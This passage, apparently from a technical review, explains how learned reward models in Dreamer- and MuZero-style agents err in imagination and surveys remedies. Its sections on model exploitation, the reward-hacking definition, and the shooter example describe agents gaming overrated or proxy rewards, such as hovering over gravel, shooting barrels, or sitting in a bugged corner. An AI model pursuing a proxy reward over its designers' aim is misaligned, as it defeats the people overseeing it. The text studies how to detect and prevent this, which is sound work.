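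In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues measured reward errors under the current policy. They trained Dreamer-type agents on four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a hopper and a walker move. For each task, they did five training runs of a million steps with Gaussian latent states and five with categorical ones like those in DreamerV2 and DreamerV3.

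The researchers made 50-step rollouts from 1,000 starting states per trained agent. In one type of rollout, the policy acted purely in imagination. In another, the agent updated its latent state with a real observation before each one-step prediction. The researchers then ran each rollout's actions in the simulator and subtracted the real reward from the predicted one.

The predicted rewards were systematically too high only when the policy acted purely in imagination, and this held for both types of latent state.

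The researchers also tested a common warning signal, disagreement within an ensemble. They trained five networks to predict the next latent state and measured how much the predictions differed. Disagreement usually means that the current state is unlike the training data. To measure the actual error, they decoded the robot's body position and compared it with the position in the simulator.

In rollouts from unfamiliar states, disagreement began high but soon fell to the level of rollouts from familiar states, even though the error in body position kept growing. Suppose the real walker has fallen while the imagined one has returned to a normal stride. The five networks have trained on thousands of normal strides, so they agree about the imagined walker's next step. Their agreement indicates only that the imagined state is familiar, so it can't be used to detect the fall.

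Plots of the latent states suggest why this happens. Rollouts from unfamiliar states moved towards regions that were common in training, which Berger and colleagues call attractor behaviour. A comparison model that directly predicted body positions became unstable instead, and its ensemble disagreement stayed high. A trained agent tends to do well in its most familiar states, so a drift towards them would raise the predicted reward. The researchers present this as an observation, since the plots are two-dimensional projections from the best run on each task.

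The policy could also explain the high predictions. It learned to seek high predicted reward, so it should favour actions whose reward the model overestimates. The researchers also generated rollouts with fixed actions, which could help separate this effect from the attractor's, but they report reward errors only for rollouts in which the policy chose the actions.

The test may also exaggerate the error in the policy's return. The policy chooses its actions in response to the imagined walker's balance, but the simulator replays them without feedback, so the simulated walker receives corrections meant for a body in a different position. It may fall even though the same policy would have kept it upright using the simulator's observations. A designer should therefore also run the policy on those observations from the same starting states and compare its average return with the imagined one.

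Imagined rewards aren't always too high. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) ran the same actions in a driving environment and in a learned model of it. The reward error again grew with depth, but the model overestimated the probability of extreme negative rewards, such as those for collisions and leaving the road.

### Crashes that barely register in imagination

In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) tested rare events in LunarLander, a simulated game much like the lander example. They trained a Dreamer-type model on 872 episodes flown by two people, which deliberately included crashes. Each observation has eight numbers describing the craft's position, speed, angle, rotation and leg contacts. They trained the reward head on observed latent states with a squared-error loss.

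At recorded crashes, where the true reward is −100, the head predicted about −80 from the observed latent state. When the model imagined the crash from 25 steps earlier, the head predicted only −7 to −10. This gap appeared in every training run tested.

A plausible cause of the shortfall of 20 with observations is that the simulator registers a crash in an internal flag that isn't part of the observation, so the head has to infer the crash from the craft's motion and position. A head trained with squared error would predict −80 if it estimated the probability of a crash at 0.8 and the reward otherwise at near zero.

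The much weaker imagined penalty affects planning. At each step, the planner tries 384 sequences of 25 actions in the model, improves them over four rounds, and executes the first action of the best one. It scores each sequence by multiplying predicted rewards by 0.2 and subtracting 2.5 times the predicted probability that the episode ends. Before discounting, the reward term for a correctly predicted crash would lower the score by 20, while a predicted reward of −10 lowers it by only 2. Smolyanskiy and Shock conclude that the planner mostly follows the smaller rewards for approaching the pad smoothly, which fits the slow, straight descents they saw.

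They also retrained the model with a reward head that reads only the 16 numbers in $z$, which each observation corrects directly, and not the 256 in the recurrent part $h$.

To measure the effect, they defined the Reward Observability Fraction. Let $\mathbf g$ be the gradient of the predicted reward with respect to the latent state, and let $P$ project it onto the directions that would change at least one of the next 25 predicted observations, in a linear approximation of the model. The fraction is

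$$\text{ROF}=\frac{\lVert P\mathbf g\rVert^2}{\lVert\mathbf g\rVert^2}.$$

With the restricted head, it rose from 0.22 to 0.28 in one pair of runs and from 0.20 to 0.28 in another. But in the first pair, the average return from planning over the last ten saved models fell from 158 to 124, perhaps because some of the reward depends on history stored in $h$. In the second pair, planning collapsed with both heads.

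The fraction also depends on the arbitrary scale at which the model stores each number in the latent state. Suppose the state has two numbers, the reward is their sum, and only the first affects future observations. The fraction is then 1/2. If the model stores the first number at three times the scale and every network compensates, all predictions stay the same, but the fraction falls to $1/(1+3^2)=0.1$. After correcting for scale in the second pair, Smolyanskiy and Shock still found a rise with the restricted head, though it was about half as large.

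### When −10 could be a fair average

A predicted reward of −10 before a crash can be correct. If one imagined rollout in ten crashes, with a reward of −100, and the other nine earn about zero, the average is −10. This matches the true expected reward if the real lander would also crash one time in ten from the same state with the same actions.

Testing only on recorded crashes hides this possibility. If 100 recorded moments each have a true crash risk of 10%, a perfect model predicts −10 for all of them. About ten end in a crash, and on those ten the model appears to be wrong by 90.

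A designer can distinguish a fair average from a missed crash in several ways:

- Sample many rollouts from one starting state with the same actions. One prediction near −100 and nine near zero indicate a range of outcomes. Ten predictions near −10 indicate that every rollout reached an ambiguous state or that the head can't read it.
- Collect all moments at which the model gives a crash a probability of about 10%, including those that ended safely. If 60% of them end in a crash, the model is far too optimistic.
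- Restore the simulator to one of these moments and rerun the same actions many times. If the craft crashes 98 times out of 100, the fair prediction is about −98.
- Add up the predicted rewards around the crash. A model that is certain of the crash but spreads it evenly over ten possible steps predicts −10 at each, and the total is −100.

The reruns matter even if the predicted probabilities match the overall frequencies. If a tenth of all descents crash, a model that predicts a 10% crash risk for every descent passes the frequency check but cannot distinguish safe descents from those that will crash.

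In LunarLander, the observation covers the craft's full physical state, and the model receives the recorded actions, so chance should explain only a small part of the gap between −10 and −100. Smolyanskiy and Shock also define the model's transition using the mean of the predicted distribution for $z$ instead of a random sample. A rollout therefore gives one prediction for each action sequence, not a set of nine safe outcomes and one crash to average.

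The head takes as input a single latent state that may lie between a crash and a safe flight. Since the head is nonlinear, its output for this state can differ from the average of its outputs for the two outcomes. The −10 is therefore more likely a missed crash than a fair average. Reruns and sums over neighbouring steps could show which it is, but Smolyanskiy and Shock don't report them.

### Offline scores that miss a planning collapse

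Smolyanskiy and Shock also investigated why planning sometimes got worse as the model trained. In one run, the planner's average return peaked at 153 and collapsed, while the model's error on held-out data kept falling. Five of eight runs with identical code collapsed. One random seed led to a collapse on one type of graphics card but not on another.

Earlier versions of the paper claimed that the Reward Observability Fraction could predict planning performance and help choose a good saved model. The current version withdraws that claim, which was based on a correlation of −0.71 within a single run. In other runs, the correlation was as high as +0.79.

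The researchers then looked for other offline warning signs. They took 27 measurements, including reward errors on observed states and over 25 imagined steps, and summarised each by its average, final value, largest fall from a peak and overall trend. This gave 108 candidates to compare with planning performance across 17 runs.

With so many candidates and so few runs, some strong correlations will appear by chance. A permutation test accounts for this by shuffling the performance results among the runs many times and recording the best correlation that any candidate reaches each time. None of the 108 candidates did better than chance. The best one, the trend in the error of the summed predicted reward, had an absolute correlation of 0.82. On 12 new runs, its correlations with two measures of planning performance were −0.17 and −0.09.

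In 10 of those 12 runs, the error in summed reward on recorded actions kept falling, including in runs where planning collapsed. The crash predictions didn't explain the collapses either, because they were about equally poor in healthy and collapsing runs. These results show that a falling reward error on recorded actions doesn't guarantee better planning. They come from one game and a few runs, so they don't rule out a useful offline warning elsewhere.

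### MuZero on unlikely actions

He and colleagues tested MuZero's reward predictions on actions that the agent rarely takes. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a sequence of $h$ actions from a real state, they measured

$$\left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}-\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r_{t+k}\right|,$$

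where $r$ is the true reward and $\hat r$ the reward predicted along the rollout. This contains no value estimate, so it tests only the predicted rewards and the imagined latent states behind them.

For the agents' own behaviour, the error was close to zero over one or two steps and grew with the horizon. The longest horizons were 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout, the same as in training. MuZero trains its reward head on imagined latent states at these depths, so this training doesn't remove the growth in error.

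He and colleagues next tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two games. In all three, the less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error. Models from early in training also made large errors on the same agent's later policies in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. An agent searching with such a model may therefore fail to recognise a better policy when it finds one.

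MuZero's search partly avoids these errors because it favours actions that the policy network considers likely. At each point in the tree, it picks the action with the highest score:

$$Q(a)+c\,\pi(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1+N(a)}.$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average return found so far, $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the action, and $\pi(a)$ is the policy network's probability for the action, known as the policy prior. The factor $c$ is about 1.25.

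Suppose the search has made 49 visits to a state without trying a hard burn. If the prior gives the burn a probability of 0.01, its bonus is $1.25\times0.01\times7$, or about 0.09. Returns lie between 0 and 1 after rescaling, so the search probably still won't try the burn. If all four actions had a probability of 0.25, the bonus would be about 2.2, enough to make the search try it.

To test the search without this protection, He and colleagues gave every action the same prior and replaced the value network with random rollouts in the model, so that the search depended on predicted rewards. This search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked to some extent in Cart Pole, but much less well than the same search with the true rules of the game.

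With the policy prior restored, the search outperformed the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. In Cart Pole, reward errors were also smaller along the paths that the search explored with the prior. The prior therefore saves computation and keeps the search near actions where the model is more accurate.

The random rollouts made this a harsh test. In Lunar Lander they could run for 128 steps, although the model had trained on only 10. The results also don't show whether the errors came from the reward head predicting the wrong rewards for imagined states or from the dynamics model producing the wrong states.

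Search can also fail because of errors in the value function. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tried a breadth-first search, which expands every action whether or not the policy favours it. Performance fell drastically, even when they replaced the learned model with the real simulator, which supplied correct rewards. The remaining errors came from the value function, which was probably less accurate for unlikely actions. A designer who wants to test the reward head through search has to remove the value network, as He and colleagues did, or check its errors separately.

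Longer searches can also expose model errors. Hamrick and colleagues had trained agents run 625 simulations per decision, compared with 10 to 50 in training for most games, and the median score fell by 4.7 percentage points. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, performance in Breakout and Ms. Pacman declined once searches reached thousands of simulations. Designers should therefore test the reward head at the depths and search sizes the agent will use.

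### Why closed-loop tests are still necessary

Each test covers only certain states and actions, which limits what a good result can establish:

| Test | What a good result supports | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Observed latent states | The head can read rewards when it has real observations | Its accuracy in imagination |
| Rollouts with recorded actions | The head and dynamics model work together on recorded behaviour | Actions that nobody recorded |
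| Current policy, same actions in a simulator | Predicted rewards are right for what the policy now does in imagination | Later policies, and behaviour with real feedback |
| Unlikely action sequences | The model can compare alternatives over the tested length | Longer sequences and other starting states |
| Rare events | The model anticipates the tested crashes and landings without many false alarms | Dangers that the test data don't contain |
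| Closed-loop test | The whole agent performs well under the tested conditions | Which part deserves the credit, and other conditions |

In a closed-loop test, the agent acts in the real environment or a simulator, and each action affects what it observes next. Small errors can therefore lead the lander into states absent from the recordings, where the reward head may make larger errors. The planning collapses in LunarLander developed over hundreds of closed-loop steps, while the offline tests covered at most 25 steps from recorded states. The policy also keeps changing during training, so a test result may not hold after another thousand updates.

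Tests inside the model can't detect a change in the environment either. *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (Schäfer, Moller and colleagues, 2026) varied the ground friction for a simulated walker controlled by DreamerV3. The policy's real reward collapsed, but the paper's measure of how far imagined movements departed from simple rules of motion stayed flat.

Closed-loop tests can mislead as well, especially if the designer uses the same episodes to choose a policy and to report its score. Smolyanskiy and Shock's best policy trained in imagination averaged 217 on the episodes used to select it and 190 on fresh ones. A policy trained without a model averaged about the same on the fresh episodes, at 184. But the policy trained in imagination scored below −100 in 5 of 100 episodes, while the model-free policy did so in 1 of 100. A designer who cares about crashes needs enough episodes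 to estimate how often they happen, and enough training runs to know whether the next agent will behave the same way.

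## Limiting the policy's use of reward errors

Model exploitation occurs when a planner or policy selects behaviour because the learned model overestimates its return. This can happen even if the model's errors average out to zero, because the agent picks the plans with the highest predicted returns, and this favours plans whose returns are overestimated.

### Why the chosen plan disappoints

Suppose a planner compares 384 plans, as the LunarLander planner in Smolyanskiy and Shock's experiments did, and every plan has a true return of 100. Suppose also that the model's errors on these plans are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The predictions are correct on average, but the largest of the 384 errors is, on average, 2.96 standard deviations above the mean. The winning plan therefore has a predicted return of about 130, which is 30 too high. With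 10 plans the overestimate would be about 15, and with 10,000 it would be about 39.

Selection is still worthwhile if the plans really differ. When both the true returns and the errors are normal and independent, the share of the winner's predicted advantage that is real is

$$\frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_R^2+\sigma_E^2},$$

where $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the true returns and $\sigma_E$ that of the errors. If both are 10, the winner's prediction is about 42 above the average plan. Half of that is real, so the planner gains 21 and overrates the plan by 21. If $\sigma_E$ doubles to 20, the predicted advantage rises to 66 but the real one falls to 13.

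Errors on real plans are rarely independent, because plans that share most of their steps also share most of their errors. Choosing between such plans inflates the prediction for the chosen plan less than if the errors were independent. But a planner that refines its best plans over several rounds, or an actor that trains for thousands of updates, tries far more than 384 candidates and keeps moving towards those whose predictions are too high.

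### When a model reverses two policies

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a precise definition. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's true return and $\hat J(\pi)$ its return in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies with

$$J(\pi)>J(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi')>\hat J(\pi).$$

Under this definition, the model predicts a higher return for the worse policy. It keeps the reward function fixed and lets the dynamics be wrong. Skalse and colleagues earlier defined reward hacking in the same way for a wrong reward function with correct dynamics.

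The main theorem covers both cases. It assumes that neither the model nor the environment gives every policy the same return, and that the set of policies includes at least one policy together with all small changes to its action probabilities. Under these assumptions, the model either ranks all policies exactly as the environment does or reverses the order of at least one pair.

The proof compares the gradients of the true and predicted returns. At each policy, a return's gradient gives the change in action probabilities that raises it fastest. If the two gradients point the same way wherever neither is zero, both returns rank all policies identically. If their directions differ at any such policy, some small change to it raises the predicted return and lowers the true one, so the two returns rank the original and changed policies in opposite orders.

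For example, suppose a policy collects a reward of 10 with probability $p$ and, separately, a reward of 5 with probability $q$. The head predicts 6 for the second reward, so the true return is $10p+5q$ and the predicted return is $10p+6q$. Lowering $p$ by 0.06 and raising $q$ by 0.11 lowers the true return by 0.05 but raises the predicted return by 0.06. This reversal is tiny, and both returns are still highest at $p=q=1$, so an exploitable model doesn't always lead to a bad policy.

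The theorem also applies when the set contains only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones. But for any finite set of policies, under mild conditions, there is a different reward function that never reverses the original's ranking of two policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that there is no equivalent guarantee for errors in the dynamics.

Since small reversals are almost unavoidable, the paper also defines a graded version. A model is $\varepsilon$-exploitable if the environment prefers one policy by more than $\varepsilon$ and the model prefers the other by more than $\varepsilon$. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest total variation distance between the true and predicted distributions of the next state (the most by which the two can differ in the probability of any set of outcomes). No such reversal is possible if

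$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\le\;\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is the safe horizon. The table shows how accurate the dynamics must be to rule out reversals larger than a tenth of the highest possible return.

| Discount $\gamma$ | Effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ | Largest allowed $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.2% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.11% |
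| 0.997 | 333 | 0.03% |

The bound is tight, so some environments reach it, but many will be safer than it implies. It applies to finite sets of states and actions, and $\delta$ is the largest error over all of them, which a designer can't measure for a learned latent state.

If the dynamics are right and the reward head is never wrong by more than $e$, the earlier bounds on the return also imply that no reversal can be larger than $e/(1-\gamma)$.

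### How acting corrects overrated rewards

Suppose the head wrongly predicts a reward of +60 for hovering above the gravel, and the actor learns to hover there. If the agent then acts in the real environment, it hovers, receives zero reward, and stores those steps in the replay buffer. Training on those steps lowers the head's prediction. An offline agent, which learns from a fixed set of recordings, learns the same behavior but never collects the zero-reward steps that would correct the prediction.

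In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how much this feedback matters, using DreamerV3 on 31 control tasks and simple games. An active agent collected its own data. A passive agent trained offline on the active agent's complete replay buffer. A tandem agent trained offline on the same batches as the active agent, in the same order, but started with different random weights.

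The offline agents generally did worse, despite learning from the same experience. In a maze where a point has to reach a goal, only the active agent succeeded. The offline policies went to places that the buffer barely covered. The typical location on the active agent's final route appeared 650 times in the buffer, compared with about 55 times for the passive agent's route and 37 for the tandem agent's.

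In another test, Chen and colleagues gave the offline agents a world model equivalent to the active agent's throughout training. Performance still fell, by amounts that varied between tasks. A model that is accurate on one policy's trajectories can therefore mislead another policy. These experiments measured the combined loss for dynamics, images, reward and continuation, so they don't show how much of the harm came from the reward head.

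Adding exploration data to the recordings reduced the problem, but expert demonstrations alone were not enough. An agent that adjusted how often it collected new data also matched the active agent, using additional real interaction equal to only 6% of its offline dataset.

### Where the correction fails

The agent can correct an overestimated reward only if it reaches the state where that reward is predicted. If the dynamics model wrongly predicts that the lander can fly through a ridge to an imagined reward on the far side, the real lander hits the ridge. The new data can correct the dynamics at the ridge, but they contain no rewards from the far side. Underestimated rewards are even harder to correct, because the predictions give the policy no incentive to visit those states.

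Sparse rewards make both problems worse. Before an agent finds its first reward, every policy it has tried has a true return of zero, so any difference between their predicted returns is entirely error, as in the example of the 384 equal plans. In DreamerV3, Hafner and colleagues guard against this by dividing returns by their typical range only when that range exceeds 1, so the actor's updates don't magnify small errors.

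In *When the World Model Lies*, Khassanov (2026) measured what happens when reward errors grow anyway, averaging results over five DreamerV3 training runs. The task was AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot navigates a maze and gets a reward only at the goal.

| Training steps | Imagined reward | Reward in replayed data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 50 |
| 300,000 | 0.80 | 0.012 | 67 |
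| 500,000 | 1.50 | 0.030 | 50 |

At 500,000 steps, the agent's return in evaluation was still below 0.05. The ratio was already 50 at 100,000 steps, but the absolute gap grew over training. In a version of the maze with frequent rewards, the gap stayed below 0.05, which supports Khassanov's view that sparse reward is the main cause.

The ratio compares the current policy in imagination with older policies in the buffer, so the two figures come from different actions. They are also comparable only if they cover the same number of steps. If 1.50 were a total over 15 imagined steps and 0.030 an average per real step, the ratio per step would be about 3.

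Khassanov also reports that a fall in the KL divergence between the encoder and the dynamics predictor predicts the gap about 50,000 steps in advance, with a correlation of −0.91. But both quantities changed steadily throughout training. In the published averages, the gap has a correlation of 0.99 with the number of training steps alone, so the KL divergence may not improve on predictions made from the step count.

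The preprint proposes three remedies: a larger weight on the dynamics loss when the KL falls below 0.5 nats, a penalty for disagreement between five reward heads, and more frequent replay of surprising rewards. Khassanov predicts that together they would shrink the gap about 14-fold, but has not measured this. The first remedy has no effect in DreamerV3 unless the designer also lowers the free-bits threshold, because free bits switch off the dynamics loss below 1 nat.

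### Shorter rollouts

The simplest remedy is to use fewer imagined steps, which gives the dynamics model less time to drift. Kwon, Delavari and Nam, in *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap*, measured this drift in a driving simulator, using a model with a Dreamer-style latent state. A probe for obstacles had an AUC of 0.85 on latent states inferred from observations, but its AUC on imagined states fell steadily to 0.71 over 15 steps. A reward head can't predict a collision if its input no longer contains information about the obstacle. However, this was a single training run, and part of the decline may reflect a change in how the latent state encodes obstacles rather than a loss of information.

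A shorter rollout relies more on the critic's value estimate for its last state, and that estimate may be less accurate than the predicted rewards. If the critic overestimates the value by 20 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the discounted error adds about 19 to the return of a 5-step rollout, 10.5 at 64 steps and 0.1 at 512.

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) found that this effect can dominate. Their offline agent learns from rollouts that often run for 64 to 512 steps. Versions with short rollouts failed because they severely overestimated values. To keep long rollouts usable, the agent trains an ensemble of models and ends a rollout when their disagreement exceeds a threshold. It performed about as well as the leading cautious methods across 33 datasets and set new records on seven of them.

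Their ensemble isn't a Dreamer or MuZero model, and they assume that the rule for ending an episode is known, which removes one source of error. Still, the result shows why a designer should measure the reward error at each depth and the critic's error separately before shortening rollouts, because shorter rollouts will make exploitation worse if the critic is the weaker part.

### Real rewards for the critic

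Hafner and colleagues also trained the critic on replayed rewards to improve value prediction where rewards are hard to predict. If the reward head predicts +5 for every step an agent hovers over gravel but the replay buffer holds zeros, training on those zeros lowers the critic's value estimate.

This loss needs no extra real experience and little extra computation, but the actor still learns only from imagined rollouts. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) changes how DreamerV3 learns its latent state and keeps the same arrangement. Although an accurate critic corrects the values in an imagined return, it doesn't remove the +5 that the reward head adds at each step before the end. The loss therefore works best against errors that have spread into the critic. Hafner and colleagues don't test it separately in their main experiments, so its contribution is unknown.

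### Penalties for disagreement

A designer can train several reward heads from different random weights and subtract a penalty when they disagree:

$$\tilde r=\operatorname{mean}(\hat r_1,\dots,\hat r_K)-\lambda\,\operatorname{std}(\hat r_1,\dots,\hat r_K).$$

Suppose five heads predict rewards of 90, 20, 60, 10 and 40 for a fast descent, and 30, 31, 29, 30 and 30 for a slow one. The averages are 44 and 30, so an agent without a penalty prefers the fast descent. The standard deviations are about 32 and 0.7. With $\lambda=1$, the scores become 12 and 29, and the agent prefers the slow descent.

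The disagreement penalty fails when the heads all make the same wrong prediction. If the encoder leaves the boulder out of the latent state, no number of heads can take it into account. The heads can also agree wrongly when the imagined latent state drifts back toward states that resemble the training data. In *Biased Dreams*, this drift lowered ensemble disagreement while the real error grew.

The penalty can also make the agent too cautious. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two slot-machine arms. Arm 0 pays out half the time, and the recorded data contain no pulls of arm 1. The ensemble disagrees about ten times as much about arm 1 as about arm 0, so an agent with a strong enough penalty always chooses arm 0 and earns about 50 over 100 pulls. An agent that tries arm 1 ten times and then keeps the better arm earns about 90 if arm 1 pays out 90% of the time, and about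 46 if it pays out 10% of the time. The penalty therefore reduces earnings by about 40 when arm 1 is the better arm, and increases them by only about 4 when it is the worse one. But if the untested arm could destroy the lander, the penalty might be well worth the lost reward.

*Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (2026) tested planning with frozen latent world models. Penalizing disagreement between predictors gave small gains on three tasks at selected weights, but stronger penalties hurt performance on two tasks, including one of those three. Rewarding disagreement lowered success in every environment at the larger weights. The paper suggests this happens because new observations can't improve a frozen model's predictions, so the agent takes risks without learning anything from them.

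Rewarding disagreement about predicted rewards can make sense for an agent that keeps learning. *DreamerV3-XP* (Bierling, 2025) added such a bonus, along with a replay buffer that favours informative episodes. The agent learned faster, particularly when rewards were sparse. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) instead biases DreamerV3's imagination towards favourable outcomes. This improved performance on sparse-reward versions of two balancing tasks, but on one of them the agent did poorly when the bias was too strong.

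The right sign for the term therefore depends on whether the agent can check its mistakes and how much damage it risks by doing so. An online agent in a simulator can use a bonus, but an agent that learns offline or whose crashes are expensive needs a penalty or no term at all.

### Filtering out uncertain rollouts

Instead of lowering predicted rewards, an agent can discard the rollouts it trusts least. Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, built this into DreamerV3, in these steps:

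1. Train five small networks to predict the encoder's features for the next frame from the current latent state and action.
2. At each imagined step, measure the variance of their predictions.
3. Keep a running mean and standard deviation of this variance for each depth, because uncertainty normally rises during a rollout.
4. Flag a state if its variance is more than two standard deviations above the mean for its depth.
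5. Discard the whole rollout if at least a quarter of its states are flagged, and train the actor and critic on the rest.

The full agent also receives a bonus for exploring uncertain states. In a simulated motorway task, its average episode reward was 476, against 375 for DreamerV3. On six control tasks where DreamerV3 struggles to learn from images, the full agent averaged 608, against 457 for DreamerV3. Filtering alone also beat DreamerV3 on the motorway task, but by a smaller margin.

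The new agent earned more reward but was not clearly safer. Crash intensity rose from 2,449 to 3,064, but the agent also drove further, 502 metres instead of 391, so the intensity per metre was about the same.

The filter may remove accurate predictions of bad outcomes along with inaccurate predictions. Suppose 100 imagined fast descents contain 70 landings at +100 and 30 crashes at −100, for a correct average of 40. Crashes are rare in the buffer, so the networks disagree about them more. If the filter discards half of the crashes and none of the landings, the average rises to about 65, and the fast descent looks better than it is. A designer should therefore compare the predicted rewards of discarded and retained rollouts.

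The filter also depends on relative uncertainty, so if the model is poor almost everywhere, the running mean rises and most rollouts pass. Because the networks predict features rather than rewards, a state that looks familiar but has a wrong predicted reward also passes.

### Asking people about imagined behaviour

People can supply rewards for behaviour that nobody has tried. In 2019, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues introduced ReQueST, which uses a learned model to synthesise trajectories, has a person label them, and trains an ensemble of reward models on the labels. The trajectories are chosen for very high or very low predicted reward, strong disagreement between the reward models, or unfamiliar states. Those with high predicted reward are the most useful against exploitation. If the ensemble predicts high reward for hovering over the gravel, a person can reject that plan before the agent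 carries it out.

In 2022, Rahtz and colleagues used ReQueST to train an agent to collect objects in a three-dimensional world, with data from human contractors. The agent showed about a tenth as much unsafe behaviour as one trained with standard reinforcement learning.

The method takes human time and needs images that people can interpret. Dreamer's decoder can provide these, but plain MuZero has no decoder. People also label rewards based on what the image shows, and these may differ from the rewards the same actions would earn in reality. In Talvitie's Shooter, a person who saw the malformed explosion might well label it a miss, although the real shot hit the bullseye.

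### Success classifiers on a frozen encoder

DiWA, a 2025 method for improving robot policies in imagination, replaces the reward head with a classifier that predicts whether the task is complete. In *Dream to Remember*, Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues (2026) reuse the classifier in their agent. They first train a world model on recordings of a robot at play and freeze it. For each task, they then train a small classifier on the latent states of demonstrations, with states after completion as positive examples and a sample of the other states as negatives.

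Several design choices limit how much the policy can exploit the classifier's errors. In imagination, each step earns 1 if the classifier predicts success and 0 otherwise, so a wrong prediction can add at most 1 per step, whereas a head with DreamerV3's bins can output enormous values. The rollout ends once the classifier's confidence exceeds 0.9, so the policy can't keep collecting reward after success. The latent state is frozen, so classification errors can't distort it. The training loss also includes a term that keeps the robot's actions close to those of the original policy, which learned from demonstrations. MuZero's policy prior similarly biases its search towards familiar actions.

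On eight simulated tasks with a drawer, a slider and lights, the original policy succeeded 63.7% of the time. Training on each task purely in imagination raised this to 79.2% with DiWA and 79.8% with *Dream to Remember*. On a real robot arm, training on three tasks in turn raised success by 40, 20 and 30 percentage points, measured over 20 test episodes per task. These gains show that the predicted successes were accurate enough to learn from. The experiments don't compare the classifier with an ordinary reward head, so they can't show that the classifier is better.

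A classifier gives less detailed feedback. It doesn't reward progress toward success, so it suits policies that already succeed sometimes. It also can't recover information that the frozen encoder has lost.

Tharwat and colleagues decided against this approach when their world model was too inaccurate. For a second benchmark, they used A2World, an existing video-trained model that had not been trained on the eight target tasks. They took real demonstrations of those tasks and used A2World to predict the outcomes of the same actions. Policies trained to imitate the real demonstrations succeeded 74.9% of the time, compared with 19.6% for policies trained to imitate the predicted ones. On tasks that A2World had been trained on, the two success rates were within a few points of each other.

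A2World therefore has no reward model. The robot learned the new tasks from the environment's real success signal and used imagined rollouts only to rehearse older skills, which requires no reward. Other designers could run the same check before training a reward head, because it needs only demonstrations and shows whether the imagined states are worth labelling.

### From symptom to remedy

The remedy to try first depends on which part of the agent is causing the problem and whether the agent can still collect real data. The table includes some remedies from earlier sections for the head and the latent state.

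| Symptom | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward is right on recorded actions but too high for the current policy | The policy has found behaviour that the model overrates | Act in the real environment and train on the results; offline, keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour |
| The head is right on observed states, and its error grows with rollout depth | The dynamics model drifts | End rollouts earlier, after checking the critic |
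| Predicted rewards are right, but imagined returns are too high | The critic overrates the last state | Train the critic on replayed rewards, or lengthen the rollouts |
| The imagined state contains the outcome, but the head misreads it | The head has trained only on observed states | Train the head on model-generated states |
| Reward heads disagree strongly | The buffer holds little data of this kind | Collect such data if it is safe; otherwise penalise or filter |
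| Reward heads agree on a wrong reward | The latent state has lost a relevant fact | Probe the latent state, then raise the reward weight or add another training signal |
| The head predicts nothing at real rewards | The rewards are rare or hard to time | Smooth the rewards |
| The agent avoids unfamiliar actions that turn out to be good | The penalty is too strong | Lower the penalty and test again |
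| Policies that imitate imagined demonstrations fail | The world model doesn't cover the task | Learn the task from real rewards |

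## Saying what the trained agent pursues

To call a predicted reward wrong, a designer has to compare it with something. There are several candidates, because "the agent maximises reward" can mean that it pursues any of four things:

- **the reward signal**, which is the number the environment returns at each step
- **the present head's output**, which is the number the reward head gives for a latent state
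- **the tracked situations**, which are the real events that went with high outputs during training
- **the designer's aim**, which the reward signal is supposed to express

In ordinary training these usually go together, so watching the agent doesn't reveal which description fits it.

### A ship that learned explosions

In a simplified version of Talvitie's Shooter, the designer wants a ship to destroy targets, and the game awards 10 points for each one destroyed. In every recorded episode, destroyed targets explode and nothing else does, so the reward head learns to output 10 for an explosion.

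A new level adds fuel barrels, which also explode, and armoured targets, which collapse without exploding. The level has a bug that awards 100 points for every step the ship spends in one corner. The dynamics model sometimes turns a near miss into a garbled latent state that the head scores as an explosion.

| Event | Reward signal | Head's output | Real explosion | Target destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
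| Ordinary target explodes | 10 | 10 | yes | yes |
| Fuel barrel explodes | 0 | 10 | yes | no |
| Armoured target collapses | 10 | 0 | no | yes |
| Ship sits in the corner | 100 | 0 | no | no |
| Model garbles a near miss | 0 | 10 | no | no |

Suppose the ship has one shell left. A barrel would explode after two steps and an ordinary target after six. With $\gamma=0.997$, MuZero's search values the barrel at $0.997^2\times10=9.94$ and the target at $0.997^6\times10=9.82$. If neither the value estimates nor the policy prior favours the target, the ship shoots the barrel. That choice fits the head's output and the tracked explosions, but not the reward signal or the designer's aim.

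DreamerV3 doesn't use the reward head to choose actions, so its behaviour reflects all the earlier versions of the head that were used to train its actor. The ship may therefore keep shooting barrels for a while after the head has learned to predict no reward for them.

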